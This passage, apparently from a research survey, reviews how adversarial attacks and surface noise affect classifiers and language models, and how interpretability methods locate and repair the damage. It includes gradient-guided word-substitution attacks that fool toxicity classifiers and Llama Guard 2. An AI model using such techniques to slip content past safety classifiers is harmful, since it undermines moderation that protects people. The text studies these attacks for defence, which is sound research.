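In *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance*, Huang, Padó and Weeber (2026) asked four open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters to rate their agreement with political statements from 1 to 7. Rewriting the statements as clefts ("it is X that...") shifted Gemma 3 4B's ratings by about 1.2 points, compared with random variation of 0.2 to 0.4 points. Replacing a verb such as "request" with "make a request" had much less effect. Activation patching can restore an answer at a different place in the model from where the rewording caused the change.

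Huang and colleagues then copied clean activations into the last token of the rewritten prompts. Copying the whole residual stream in the middle to late layers restored most of the original ratings, and the pattern was similar across the rewrites they patched. They suggest that once a rewrite has shifted the rating, much the same mechanism carries the shift to the output.

That conclusion needs more evidence. The last token's final activation determines the rating, so patches in late layers are partly guaranteed to work. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not find where the shift began. Two rewrites can also act at the same layer and token but push the activation in different directions, as they did in Qwen.

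A failed patch is as hard to interpret as a successful one. Han and colleagues patched the tokens where the two versions of a maths problem differed. This repaired 43 of 60 failures in Llama 3 8B, 3 of 60 in Mistral 7B and none of 60 in Qwen2.5 7B. They conclude that failures are localised in Llama and spread out in the other two models. But rewriting "$5" as "5 dollars" can change the number of tokens, so some patches may have failed because the token positions did not match.

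Hu and colleagues measured how far a patch differs from a real change of input. They copied the last token's activation at layer 54 from the rewritten question into the clean one, and compared the effect with that of giving Qwen the whole rewritten question. In symbols,

$$P = C + R_{\text{context}}$$

where $P$ is the change in the margin caused by the full rewrite, $C$ is the change caused by the patch, and $R_{\text{context}}$ is the difference between them. Across 601 rewrites, the average size of $P$ was 1.15 and that of $C$ was 0.90. The average gap was 0.39, about a third of the rewrite's own effect.

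The gap arises because the patch changes the activation at only one token. The ten layers after the patch also use the other tokens' activations, which still come from the clean question. The gradient at the clean activation predicted $C$ with an average error of 0.18, and averaging gradients along the path from the clean to the rewritten activation reduced this to 0.13. Neither calculation includes the rest of the question, so approximating the patch's effect more accurately does not reduce the gap.

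The other tokens influence the last token's activation even across two layers. When Hu and colleagues copied only the last token's activation at layer 52 and let Qwen compute the next two layers, the resulting change at layer 54 had an average error of 48% relative to the change that the full rewrite produced. To explain how a rewrite changes an answer, researchers therefore also have to trace the information that the last token receives from the rest of the question.

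## What do optimised attacks exploit, and what changes in a model trained to resist them?

A rewrite breaks a correct answer when it happens to move the activations in a harmful direction. An optimised attack searches for such a direction, which helps explain why gradient-guided tokens harmed GPT-2 more than random tokens in the same positions. Most research on why these searches succeed uses image classifiers, because an attacker can change every pixel by an amount too small for people to notice. One main explanation is that the training data contain patterns that predict the right answer but that a tiny change to the input can reverse. The other is that models represent more features than they have dimensions, so the features interfere with one another.

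### Fragile features in the data

Ilyas and colleagues made the case for fragile features in 2019, in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They defined a feature as a function $\phi$ that scores how strongly an input points to each class. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, write the two conditions that matter as

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}_y \cdot \phi(x)\big] \ge \rho \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta \in \Delta} \mathbf{1}_y \cdot \phi(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma$$

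where $\mathbf{1}_y$ picks out the score for the right class. A feature that meets the condition on the left is useful. It is robustly useful if it also meets the one on the right, after an attacker has made the worst permitted change $\delta$. A fragile feature is useful on clean inputs but not after such a change.

Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, repeated the best-known experiment of Ilyas and colleagues on five sets of medical images:

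1. They trained a classifier on the original images.
2. For each image it classified correctly, they picked a class at random and changed the pixels very slightly until the classifier gave that class.
3. They labelled the changed image with the new class. To a radiologist, it would look like the original image with a wrong label.
4. They trained a new classifier on these images alone and tested it on unaltered images with the correct labels.

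The new classifier reached 59% accuracy on tissue slides, where chance is 11%, and 82% on chest X-rays, where chance is 50%. It also beat chance on the other three datasets. The visible content of the training images had no connection to their labels, so the classifier must have learned from the tiny changes. Those changes must also have resembled patterns in real images, or they would not have helped on the unaltered test set.

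Crawford and colleagues got similar results on ordinary photographs, but they thought some attacks might instead exploit a flaw in one particular set of weights, which they call an adversarial bug. To tell the two apart, they trained four more copies of each classifier from different random seeds and measured how much an attack on the original changed the copies' average output. An attack had probably altered a feature of the data if the copies also predicted a different class, and had probably exploited a bug if their output barely changed. Many of the smallest successful attacks exploited bugs, while larger ones mostly altered features.

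They checked this by randomly flipping, cropping, rotating and recolouring the attacked images. After an ordinary attack, the classifier still gave the attacker's chosen class for 95% of the images. When they had designed the attack not to affect the copies, the classifier returned to the right answer for 86%. Fragile features therefore explain many attacks but not all.

Incomplete training may explain some adversarial vulnerability. According to *Adversarial Vulnerability from On-Manifold Inseparability and Poor Off-Manifold Convergence*, standard training learns slowly in directions in which images vary very little, so a classifier that needs those directions to separate the classes may remain easy to attack along them.

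### Interference between features

In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage and colleagues traced the problem to how a network stores its features. If most features are absent from any given input, a network can represent more of them than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. This arrangement is called superposition. Suppose that feature $i$ has strength $a_i$ and a direction $v_i$ of length 1. When the network reads feature $j$ from the activation $h$, it gets

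$$v_j^{\top} h = a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i\, v_j^{\top} v_i$$

The sum is interference from the other features. It is small on normal inputs because few features are active, but an attacker can activate many of them slightly. If 100 features each overlap with feature $j$ by 0.1, raising each by 0.05 adds 0.5 to the reading for $j$.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) tested whether packing more features into the same number of dimensions makes a network more vulnerable. They gave small networks 100 features to store in 20 dimensions and then reconstruct. When the features were made rarer, the networks stored more of them and generally became more vulnerable. Gorton and Lewis also tested the reverse with adversarial training, which teaches a model to give the right output on inputs altered to cause errors. Networks trained this way stored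 fewer features. In one comparison, features overlapped about twice as much on average in the network without adversarial training as in the network with it.

The amount of superposition only partly explained how vulnerable the networks were. Vulnerability dipped when the networks arranged their features in opposite pairs, and some adversarially trained networks were more robust than their level of superposition would predict. Gorton and Lewis suspect that some arrangements of features are easier to attack than others.

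Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, derived which attack should work best. In their toy task, each input number is evidence for one class, and the right answer is the class with the most evidence. They could therefore check whether an attack had fooled the network or had changed the right answer. If the matrix $W_e$ turns the input into an activation, and the network reads the evidence for classes $j$ and $k$ along $w_j$ and $w_k$, the most efficient change from $j$ to $k$ is

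$$\delta \propto W_e^{\top}(w_k - w_j)$$

Attacks found by gradient search had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with this prediction, while random changes had a similarity of about 0. When each class had its own perpendicular direction, none of 1,000 attempts fooled the network.

The evidence from a real image classifier is weaker. Stevinson and colleagues trained a vision transformer, which processes patches of an image much as a language model processes tokens, to sort photographs into ten classes. They then compressed its final activations into between two and ten dimensions. Under a weak attack, the model kept 62% of its correct answers with two dimensions and 82% with ten. Under an attack five times as strong, it kept only 5% and 11%. Ten dimensions are enough to give each class its own direction, so something else probably caused most of the damage from the stronger attack, possibly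 including interference in earlier layers.

It is hard to choose between the two explanations on this evidence, and both could be true of the same model. Gorton and Lewis argue that interference could also account for the experiment with mislabelled images, because an attack activates combinations of features that are useful for real images. Transfer of attacks between models doesn't settle the matter either, because it should result from both fragile features in shared training data and similar arrangements of overlapping features. In the toy task, transfer rose from 5% to 98% as the networks' arrangements became more alike.

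### A network that adds by turning angles

Researchers can test an explanation more directly if they know the network's whole algorithm. *Attacking the Representation Manifold*, a 2026 study, used networks trained on modular addition, in which counting returns to zero on reaching a fixed number $p$. With $p = 113$, 100 + 20 = 7.

The network represents each number as a point on a circle, like an hour on a clock. To add two numbers, it adds their angles. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) describes how a network can do this by multiplying coordinates, using the identity

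$$\cos(u+v) = \cos u \cos v - \sin u \sin v$$

and a similar one for the sine. The network uses several circles at once. On the circle with frequency $k$, the number $a$ sits at the angle $2\pi k a/p$, so consecutive numbers are $k$ steps apart. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) gives the resulting logit for each candidate answer $c$ as

$$z_c = \sum_k \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(a+b-c)}{p}\right)$$

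Every cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is the right answer. A single frequency would leave a tiny margin. With $p = 113$ and only $k = 1$, the right answer scores 1 and its neighbours score 0.9985. Adding a second frequency, $k = 15$, increases the lead over the closest rival from 0.0015 to 0.17, because numbers that are close together on one circle are usually far apart on the other. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) calls the algorithm a majority vote among frequencies.

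### Why the attack uses the network's own frequencies

The network receives $a$ as a list of 113 numbers, with a 1 in position $a$ and 0 everywhere else. An attack adds a small amount $\delta_j$ at each position $j$. On the circle with frequency $k$, the horizontal coordinate of $a$ then becomes

$$\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k a}{p}\right) + \sum_{j} \delta_j \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k j}{p}\right)$$

The terms in the sum add up if the $\delta_j$ form a wave of frequency $k$, and cancel exactly if they form a wave of any other frequency. The smallest effective attack should therefore consist of waves at the frequencies the network uses. A change of total length 1 moves the coordinate by about 7.5 if it is shaped as the right wave, but by at most 1 if it is confined to a single position.

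*Attacking the Representation Manifold* separates the effect of an attack into a change of phase and a change of amplitude. A change of phase turns the point around its circle, so the network reads a different number. A change of amplitude moves the point towards or away from the centre, which weakens or strengthens that frequency's vote. If the network multiplies the coordinates exactly, the logit becomes

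$$z_c = \sum_k r_k \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(a+b-c)}{p} + \varphi_k\right)$$

where $\varphi_k$ is the change of phase and $r_k$ the new amplitude. Changing one frequency is not enough, as Stevinson and colleagues point out, because the others still favour the right answer. A successful attack has to change several at once.

The study found that successful attacks concentrated on the network's own frequencies. Attacks restricted to those frequencies worked about as well as a gradient search with full access to the network.

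In an earlier experiment, Stevinson and colleagues measured how large a change it took to make a network get 0 + 0 wrong. The network used about seven of the 56 possible frequencies for $p = 113$. A gradient search needed a change of length 0.17, and a combination of waves built from the algorithm, without gradients, needed 0.22. Changing a single position took 0.97. Adding the same amount to every position took 6.20, which makes sense because a constant contains none of the waves the network uses.

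The same reasoning explains which attacks transfer. None of the attacks in Stevinson and colleagues' experiment worked on networks with different frequencies, and *Attacking the Representation Manifold* found that the overlap between two networks' features predicted transfer between them. Networks that learn the same task can end up with different frequencies because, according to *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, the frequencies compete during training and the random starting weights help determine which ones win.

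This network is vulnerable because its algorithm depends on precise angles. Its features are perpendicular, so interference between them cannot be the cause. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary.

### Why a prediction is stronger evidence

After an attack succeeds, a researcher can usually find an explanation that fits. If the changes had concentrated on other frequencies, the researcher might have proposed that the attack avoided the network's strongest features. Making the prediction beforehand prevents this. There are about 232 million ways to choose seven frequencies out of 56, and nearly all of them would have counted against the explanation being tested.

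The network's first layer passes on only the frequencies it uses, so the gradient can contain only those frequencies, whatever the later layers do. The match between the gradient's frequencies and the network's is therefore good evidence of how the network represents numbers, but weak evidence of how it adds them. The attack that Stevinson and colleagues built without gradients was a harder test, because it could succeed only if the later layers responded to the altered angles roughly as the algorithm implies.

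### What training changes in this network

The same account predicts that adversarial training makes the network more robust by getting it to use more frequencies. An attacker then has to alter the contributions of more frequencies with a change of the same length. If the attacker spreads that change evenly over four times as many frequencies, the shift at each one is half as large. The extra frequencies take up capacity that the network could have used elsewhere, which is one possible reason why robustness involves a trade-off.

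Stevinson and colleagues tried certified training, which aims for a mathematical guarantee that no input change within a set size will alter the answer. At one attack size, accuracy rose from 0% to 85%. After training, attacks needed to be larger, but the weakness remained, because these larger attacks still succeeded by disturbing the same kind of frequencies.

Using more frequencies may accompany robustness without causing it. *Grokking Can Be Steered* describes a learning rule that makes a network use more frequencies without adversarial training. If a network trained with that rule also resisted attacks better, the additional frequencies would be the likely reason.

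The experiment requires adding a small fraction of one number to another, but text changes only in whole tokens. The direction inside a language model in which the smallest change alters its output may therefore not correspond to any text.

### Adversarial training in image classifiers

No one has fully worked out the algorithm an image classifier uses, so researchers compare models trained in different ways. The table shows two of the medical image sets that Mouton and colleagues used in their tests. The corruptions include blur, noise and contrast changes, and neither model had seen any of them in training.

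| Images | Standard training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides, clean | 89% | 76% |
| Tissue slides, corrupted | 25% | 46% |
| Retinal scans, clean | 83% | 73% |
| Retinal scans, corrupted | 28% | 61% |

Under optimised attack, the standard models classified almost no images correctly in any of the five datasets, while the adversarially trained ones scored 57% to 74%. Mouton and colleagues used AutoAttack, a strong collection of attacks, so gradient masking is less likely to explain the difference. The results are consistent with adversarial training making the models ignore fragile features, which help on clean images but fail on altered ones. On chest X-rays, however, adversarial training did not improve accuracy under corruption. The study also used only images 32 pixels wide.

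Crawford and colleagues found that adversarial training protected models against bugs as well as discouraging fragile features. Larger changes could still alter the features an adversarially trained model used, but on photographs this took changes of up to 32 brightness levels out of 255 per pixel.

Ilyas and colleagues also tried to remove the fragile features from the data by rebuilding the training images from the representations of an adversarially trained model. When Crawford and colleagues repeated this, a model trained normally on the rebuilt images was only 2% accurate under attack, compared with 62% for an adversarially trained model under the same attack. Their measurements suggest that the rebuilt images still contained fragile features, so the comparison does not show how much of adversarial training's protection comes from avoiding them.

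Gorton and Lewis looked for changes in superposition in ResNet18, an image classifier. They could not measure superposition directly because nobody has a full list of the model's features. Instead, they trained sparse autoencoders to reconstruct its activations from a few features at a time. Reconstruction was more accurate for the more robust versions of the model, which suggests that their features overlapped less. But the result also fits the explanation that attacks exploit fragile features, because adversarial training may make a model ignore those features and so leave less in its activations to reconstruct.

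They also found that in the last part of the network, attacks with many gradient steps activated 2.8 times as many features as clean images did, while a one-step attack left the number almost unchanged. Interference would produce such an increase, but the count alone cannot show that the extra features caused the errors.

*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) analysed the frequencies of attacks on vision transformers, as the modular addition study did for its networks. In an image, low frequencies describe broad shapes and high frequencies describe fine detail. On ImageNet photographs, the standard model relied more on middle frequencies than the adversarially trained one. Nobody had worked out beforehand which frequencies the model's algorithm needed, so the analysis describes the attacks but does not test a mechanism.

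### Inside a vision transformer trained on blur and noise

*A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (Gao, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines how such training affects successive layers. The researchers fine-tuned separate copies of a standard vision transformer on 10,000 images with either Gaussian blur or Gaussian noise. Despite the title, these are ordinary corruptions, so the results may not apply to models trained to resist optimised attacks.

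Fine-tuning on the strongest blur raised accuracy on new blurred images from 65% to 75%. The share of these images with the right class among the model's ten highest-scoring answers rose from 90% to 95%. Much of the accuracy gain therefore came from moving the right class into first place when it already ranked in the top ten. Training on blur barely helped with noise, and training on noise barely helped with blur. Accuracy on clean images hardly changed.

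Gao and colleagues then made three internal measurements:

- **Predictions at each layer.** They applied the final classifier to the activations of earlier layers. On corrupted images, the right class came out on top at an earlier layer after fine-tuning, especially for blur. The models trained on the strongest corruption pulled ahead in the middle to late layers.
- **Attention.** They compared how widely attention spread over clean and corrupted images. Fine-tuning on blur changed this difference, while fine-tuning on noise affected it mainly in layers 2 to 5.
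- **Features.** They used sparse autoencoders on the second-to-last layer to compare the features of each image with those of its corrupted version. The similarity was almost the same before and after fine-tuning on blur.

Gao and colleagues infer from the third measurement that the improvement may not depend on fundamental changes in the model's representations. That is a broad conclusion to draw from one layer, and cosine similarity can miss a small change in a direction that matters for the answer. The attention result is also hard to interpret. Gao and colleagues suggest that training on blur helped the model focus on particular parts of the image, but they also describe the original model's attention to blurred images as more concentrated than the trained model's.

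The study did not patch or switch off any component, so it does not identify which ones produced the improvement, though it narrows the search to the middle and late layers. Copying activations from the fine-tuned model into the original one, layer by layer, would test whether the change happens there.

### Locating a weakness in a language model

*Detecting and Understanding Vulnerabilities in Language Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (García-Carrasco et al., 2024) proposed an early method for finding which parts of a language model an attack affects, and demonstrated it on GPT-2 Small with the task of completing three-letter acronyms. The method first uses activation patching to find the circuit for the task. It then generates inputs that make the model fail and measures how each component in the circuit contributes to the logits on those inputs.

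This narrows the search from the whole model to a few components that already have a known role. It can't by itself show where the failure began. A head might favour the wrong letter because it works badly on the altered input, or because an earlier component sent it the wrong information. Patching the input to that head would help distinguish these cases. The method also depends on how complete the circuit is, since an attack may affect the answer through components outside it.

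### Word endings in Polish and English

Walkowiak, Klonowski and colleagues (2025), in *Unpacking Robustness in Inflectional Languages*, asked whether a model's handling of word endings affects its robustness. Polish nouns usually change their endings according to their role in the sentence, while English nouns change much less. The researchers compared separate Polish, Czech and English classifiers. The English classifiers were more robust than the others to some attacks when classifying topics, but less robust to most attacks when classifying sentiment. The datasets also differed in text length and number of classes, so the differences in robustness may have little to do with language.

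For a closer comparison, the researchers trained one multilingual model, XLM-RoBERTa, to classify Polish and English reviews as positive or negative. They then built three sets of parallel texts by replacing nouns with synonyms. In one Polish set, the synonyms had the same form in several grammatical cases, and in the other they had regular endings. The third set was in English. Each set had 244 pairs, and the researchers kept only pairs in which the replacement changed the model's prediction.

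For each set, they built circuits from the 50 to 300 connections that scored highest in edge attribution patching. They averaged gradients between the original and altered activations to make the scores more reliable. The circuit for nouns with regular endings included five heads in the first layer that were missing from the circuit for nouns with unchanging forms. This difference appeared at every circuit size, which suggests the heads respond to word endings.

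Walkowiak and colleagues then tested whether each circuit could perform the task on its own. The table shows accuracy for the circuits with 50 connections, on clean texts and under four attacks. TextBugger mostly changes characters, and the other three replace whole words.

| Circuit | Clean | TextBugger | TextFooler | WordNetTextFooler | BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polish, unchanging forms | 70.2% | 56.0% | 55.0% | 62.1% | 67.2% |
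| Polish, regular endings | 89.1% | 85.7% | 67.5% | 81.9% | 87.5% |
| English | 85.5% | 77.0% | 66.7% | 73.4% | 84.4% |

Walkowiak and colleagues conclude that components for word endings make the model more robust. The circuit for regular endings had the highest accuracy under every attack, but also on clean text. The circuit for unchanging forms already had low accuracy before any attack, so its low accuracy under attack is weak evidence about robustness.

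The English circuit is a better comparison. Under TextBugger, accuracy was 3.4 points below clean accuracy for the Polish circuit with regular endings and 8.5 points below for the English circuit. Under TextFooler, the gap was slightly larger for the Polish circuit. It would make sense for the Polish circuit to do better against changed characters if it tracks the form of words. But the clean and attacked figures come from different texts, so these differences are only approximate.

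The larger circuits add little support. Those with 75 or more connections scored 44% to 60% on clean text, close to guessing between two classes, while the full model scored 90% to 94%. A circuit that can't do the task on clean text can't show what protects the model when someone alters the text, but Walkowiak and colleagues include these circuits in the averages that support their conclusion.

The researchers also did not switch off the five heads in the full model and attack it again. That test would show whether the heads protect the model or only respond to the replacement nouns. They suggest that training on languages with more word endings could improve robustness, but testing this needs a different experiment, because all three circuits come from a single model that had learned both languages.

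## Does finding the responsible part show where to repair the model?

Knowing which layers a typo disrupts may not tell a developer which layers to change. "The layer responsible for a failure" can mean the layer where the manipulation changes the representation most, the layer where restoring the clean activation recovers the answer, or the layer where a small trained correction helps. *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate* (Labiosa, Buff and colleagues, 2026) measured all three in the same models and found that these were often different layers.

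Earlier research on stored facts found that some layers were better to edit than others, almost regardless of where patching had located the fact. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, took 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, could complete correctly. For each fact, they added noise to the subject's name and used activation patching to find the layers whose clean activations restored the answer. They then edited one layer at a time to make the model give a false answer. If a fact is easiest to change where the model stores it, these edits should have worked best in the layers with the strongest patching effect. But the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the patching results raised this only to 94.8%.

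### How far noise spreads through the layers

Labiosa and colleagues tested five models with 3.8 to 9 billion parameters on six kinds of surface noise: typos, scanning errors, stray spaces, swapped capitals, speech-like errors and homophones. At each layer, they averaged the activations over all the tokens of a question and measured the cosine distance between the clean and noisy versions, which they call layer-wise representation divergence. Averaging lets them compare versions with different numbers of tokens, but it can hide a large change at a single word. Each model followed one of two patterns.

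| Model | Share of the initial divergence gone by the last layer | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5 | 34–60% | Later layers absorb the damage |
| Gemma 2 9B | 21–51% | Later layers absorb the damage |
| Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen2.5 7B | 0–5% | The damage builds up |

Homophones were an exception, because 35% to 40% of their divergence disappeared even in the last three models. Damage built up more in larger models of the same family. In Qwen2.5, the average divergence in the last third of the layers was 1.6 times that in the first third for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, 2.9 times for the 7-billion model and 4.1 times for the 14-billion model.

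Phi-3.5 was no more robust than Llama 3, even though it absorbed the damage in a way that looks like restoration. When Labiosa and colleagues tried three new kinds of typo, Phi-3.5's final divergence was less than a quarter of Llama 3's. Yet Phi-3.5 kept only 60% to 72% of its correct answers, while Llama 3 kept 87% to 90%.

### Where clean activations rescue the answer

The researchers then took questions that a model answered correctly without noise but incorrectly with it. They patched the clean activations into the noisy run one layer at a time and counted how many answers this corrected. As a check, they also patched every layer at once. This corrected 100% of the answers in Phi-3.5 and 90% in Llama 3 but at most 67% in the other three models, so they treated the patching results as reliable only for the first two.

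Patching worked best in layers 1 to 8 of Phi-3.5 and layer 1 of Llama 3, counting from zero. It tended to rescue fewer answers in layers with more divergence, with a rank correlation of −0.88 in Phi-3.5 and −0.72 in Llama 3.

These correlations rest on little data. Neighbouring layers give similar results, so a whole model provides only about as much information as three to five independent layers. Part of the correlation could come from how patching works with long answers. As a model generates an answer, it keeps using what every layer computed about the question. Patching an early layer also corrects all the later ones, while patching a late layer leaves the earlier ones corrupted. Patching deeper layers would therefore rescue fewer answers, whatever caused the failures. Since divergence in Llama 3 rises with depth, this alone would make the correlation negative.

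The negative correlation for Phi-3.5 is harder to explain, because Labiosa and colleagues describe both its divergence and its patching effect as greatest in the early layers. The correlation can be negative only if divergence peaks at the very start and has dropped by the layers where patching works best.

### Training a correction in different layers

To test repairs, the researchers used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a model's weight matrix $W$ and trains a small addition to it:

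$$W' = W + BA$$

$B$ has only a few columns, and $A$ has the same number of rows. This study used four. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers, while $A$ and $B$ together contain 32,768. Labiosa and colleagues trained these adapters on noisy problems from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems that models solve by writing out their reasoning. Most adapters covered a block of five layers, and the researchers trained each one three times. The table shows the average change in accuracy on noisy problems, in percentage points.

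| Layers with an adapter | Phi-3.5 | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | −1.4 | −0.6 | −2.5 |
| 5–9 | −0.9 | −4.0 | −6.4 |
| 10–14 (8–11 in Qwen) | −5.3 | −7.8 | Not trained |
| 15–19 | −3.5 | −3.4 | −2.7 |
| 20–24 (20–23 in Qwen) | −0.1 | −0.3 | +0.4 |
| 27–31 (24–27 in Qwen) | +0.2 | +0.3 | +1.1 |
| All | −8.6 | −13.6 | −9.9 |

Even the best adapters barely helped. Labiosa and colleagues advise developers to use the deepest layers by default and not to place adapters where divergence or patching is strongest. The table supports the advice about the deepest layers better than the advice about divergence and patching. In Phi-3.5, patching had the strongest effect in layers 1 to 8, but adapters there lost only about a point, much less than in layers 10 to 14. The 7.8-point loss in Qwen came from layers that two other measures, based on the model's weights and gradients, had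 ranked as the best place for an adapter. In Llama 3, the worst block in the table overlaps with the layers where patching had the strongest effect, but when the researchers later trained a new set of adapters, layers 10 to 14 lost 12.2 points. Divergence was a reasonable guide in Qwen and Llama 3, where it was high in the last layers and adapters did the least harm there.

The other two models provide little evidence. No adapter changed Gemma's accuracy by more than 0.7 points. Mistral lost up to 19.4 points, but retraining one of its adapters at a fifth of the learning rate produced a gain of 0.1 points, so Labiosa and colleagues excluded Mistral from their conclusions. The other models were trained at the same original rate as Mistral, so a lower rate might have reduced their losses too.

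Early layers can be good places for adapters that teach a model a task, even if they are poor places for adapters that repair the effects of noise. Zuo, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Mechanistic Insights into LoRA*, ranked layers by how much a model's predictions changed when they switched off each layer's attention or MLP output. In a small Qwen model, the top layers for all four datasets included the first three. They then trained Qwen2.5 1.5B with adapters in only the highest-ranked 30% of layers, and it scored 59.1% on commonsense questions, compared with 56.9% with adapters in every layer. The advantage disappeared in models with 8 and 32 billion parameters. Another way of choosing layers worked less well. *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (2026) placed adapters in the BERT layers that fine-tuning changes most. This did not consistently beat random placement, and spreading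 the adapters over all layers usually worked better.

### Why an early correction might do harm

Labiosa and colleagues propose that an early adapter does harm because it also changes how the model processes clean text, and every later layer receives the altered activations. They call this cascade disruption. To measure it, they ran clean questions through each model with and without an adapter. The activations were identical before the adapted layers, diverged there and stayed different to the end. Total disruption was greatest for the earliest adapters. Across the six blocks in each of four models, greater disruption tended to accompany worse results on noisy problems, with rank correlations of −0.43 to −0.66, but six blocks are too few to establish the relationship in any single model.

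The total includes the divergence at every later layer, so an early adapter scores higher partly because more layers follow it. Cascade disruption also can't be the whole explanation, because it implies that adapters in the first block should do the most harm, but in Phi-3.5 and Qwen, adapters in the middle layers did far more harm.

The training may also have harmed the models' general problem-solving. Adapters in all layers lowered accuracy by 8 to 14 points on clean problems and by about as much on noisy ones. Training the same adapters on clean problems would show how much of this loss was due to noise.

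### A gain that came from cutting answers short

Labiosa and colleagues had earlier believed that they had found a successful repair, but their test was flawed. They had trained an adapter in layers 15 to 19 of Phi-3.5 with an extra term that kept the model's activations close to their original values, and accuracy on noisy problems appeared to rise by 7.3 points. The test stopped every answer after 100 tokens and scored the many solutions that had not yet reached the final number as empty. An adapter could therefore raise the model's score by shortening its answers, without improving its reasoning.

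When the researchers allowed 512 tokens, the same adapter lowered accuracy by 3.5 points. An adapter in the last layers of Qwen went from an apparent gain of 11.6 points to a loss of 7.5. The adapter results in the table come from the 512-token test. Researchers can make the same mistake in other studies of written reasoning whenever a repair changes the answers' length.

### Patches use information that a repair does not have

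A patch can restore an answer because it copies activations from the clean text. A model in use receives only the noisy text, so any repair has to infer the intended text from that. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* tested input repair on four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Putting back the original tokens of the misspelt words restored accuracy completely, necessarily so because this recreates the clean question. An automatic corrector given only the misspelt text detected misspelt words fairly well and recovered the right word 67% to 70% of the time, but it did not significantly improve accuracy in any of eight combinations of model and task.

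On GSM8K, the typos made 77% of correct answers wrong when they changed a number, compared with 33% when they changed only other words. If a typo turns "16 apples" into "61 apples", the question may contain no sign of the error, and in that case knowing exactly which layers process the number would not help repair the model.

A partial repair can do harm. In the same study, restoring only the clean attention patterns lowered accuracy further in three of the four models, probably because the heads then attended to the right places but read the wrong content. Restoring only the clean token vectors clearly helped in just one model. Restoring both recovered 45% to 71% of the lost accuracy in three models.

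Even when a model has the information it needs, researchers may not be able to make it use that information. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) studied clinical cases in which Qwen 2.5 7B missed many hazards, although linear probes could detect hazards almost perfectly from its activations. Adding a learned direction to the activations corrected 19 of 79 missed hazards, but made the model miss 4 of the 65 it had detected correctly.

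### Switching off heads in toxicity classifiers

In *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, Furniturwala and Zubiaga (2025) report a more successful repair. They fine-tuned two older models, BERT and RoBERTa, to classify text as toxic or harmless. They trained one version of each on Jigsaw, a set of comments written by people, and another on ToxiGen, a set of statements about minority groups written by GPT-3. They then attacked the classifiers by replacing words, using gradients to choose the replacements. For example, replacing "observations" with "terms" made a classifier label one insult as harmless.

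The attacks succeeded on 33% to 69% of texts, depending on the classifier. Furniturewala and Zubiaga took the texts where the attack succeeded and switched off each of the 144 attention heads in turn. Accuracy on these texts started close to zero because they were selected for being misclassified. On Jigsaw, switching off the most vulnerable head raised accuracy by 50.5 points in BERT and 70.4 in RoBERTa. On ToxiGen, the gain was about 23.5 points in both models. Heads chosen on half of the attacked texts worked equally well on the other half, to within a point.

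They also compared switching off two heads with adversarial training and with adding attacked texts to the training data. The table shows accuracy on attacked texts.

| Classifier | Two heads off | Adversarial training | Attacked texts added to training |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, Jigsaw | 66% | 43% | 66% |
| RoBERTa, Jigsaw | 73% | 69% | 59% |
| BERT, ToxiGen | 29% | 35% | 45% |
| RoBERTa, ToxiGen | 30% | 39% | 59% |

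Switching off the heads lowered scores on clean text by at most one point. Adding attacked texts to the training data lowered them by 6 to 11 points on Jigsaw but not at all on ToxiGen. Furniturewala and Zubiaga conclude that switching off heads works best when a classifier depends heavily on one head, as both classifiers did on Jigsaw.

The Jigsaw results may simply reflect a shift towards calling comments harmless. Only 583 of the 7,400 attacked comments were toxic, so at least 88% of the successful attacks on BERT and 76% of those on RoBERTa made a harmless comment look toxic. A classifier that called everything harmless would have scored at least that well on these texts, better than switching off two heads did.

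These heads do seem to push the classifier towards "toxic". With two heads switched off, RoBERTa's loss of accuracy on clean Jigsaw comments rose from 1.7 points when 10% of the comments were toxic to 36.9 points when 90% were. These figures imply that it missed about 41 more of every 100 toxic comments and wrongly flagged about 3 fewer of every 100 harmless ones. The loss on clean text is therefore small only when toxic comments are rare. Separate accuracy figures for toxic and harmless attacked texts would show how much of the gain is real robustness.

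Furniturewala and Zubiaga also tested Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier with 8 billion parameters and 1,024 heads. Switching off one head in its second layer raised accuracy on attacked ToxiGen statements by 37.3 points. The heads that mattered most on clean text were in layers 7 to 14, so removing the vulnerable head might do less harm than it did in the Jigsaw classifiers. But the researchers did not measure the effect on clean text for this model.

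Repairing a part successfully does not prove that it caused the failure. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found that the best possible edits at random locations could change a model's behaviour as effectively as retraining the whole model.

### Differences between demographic groups

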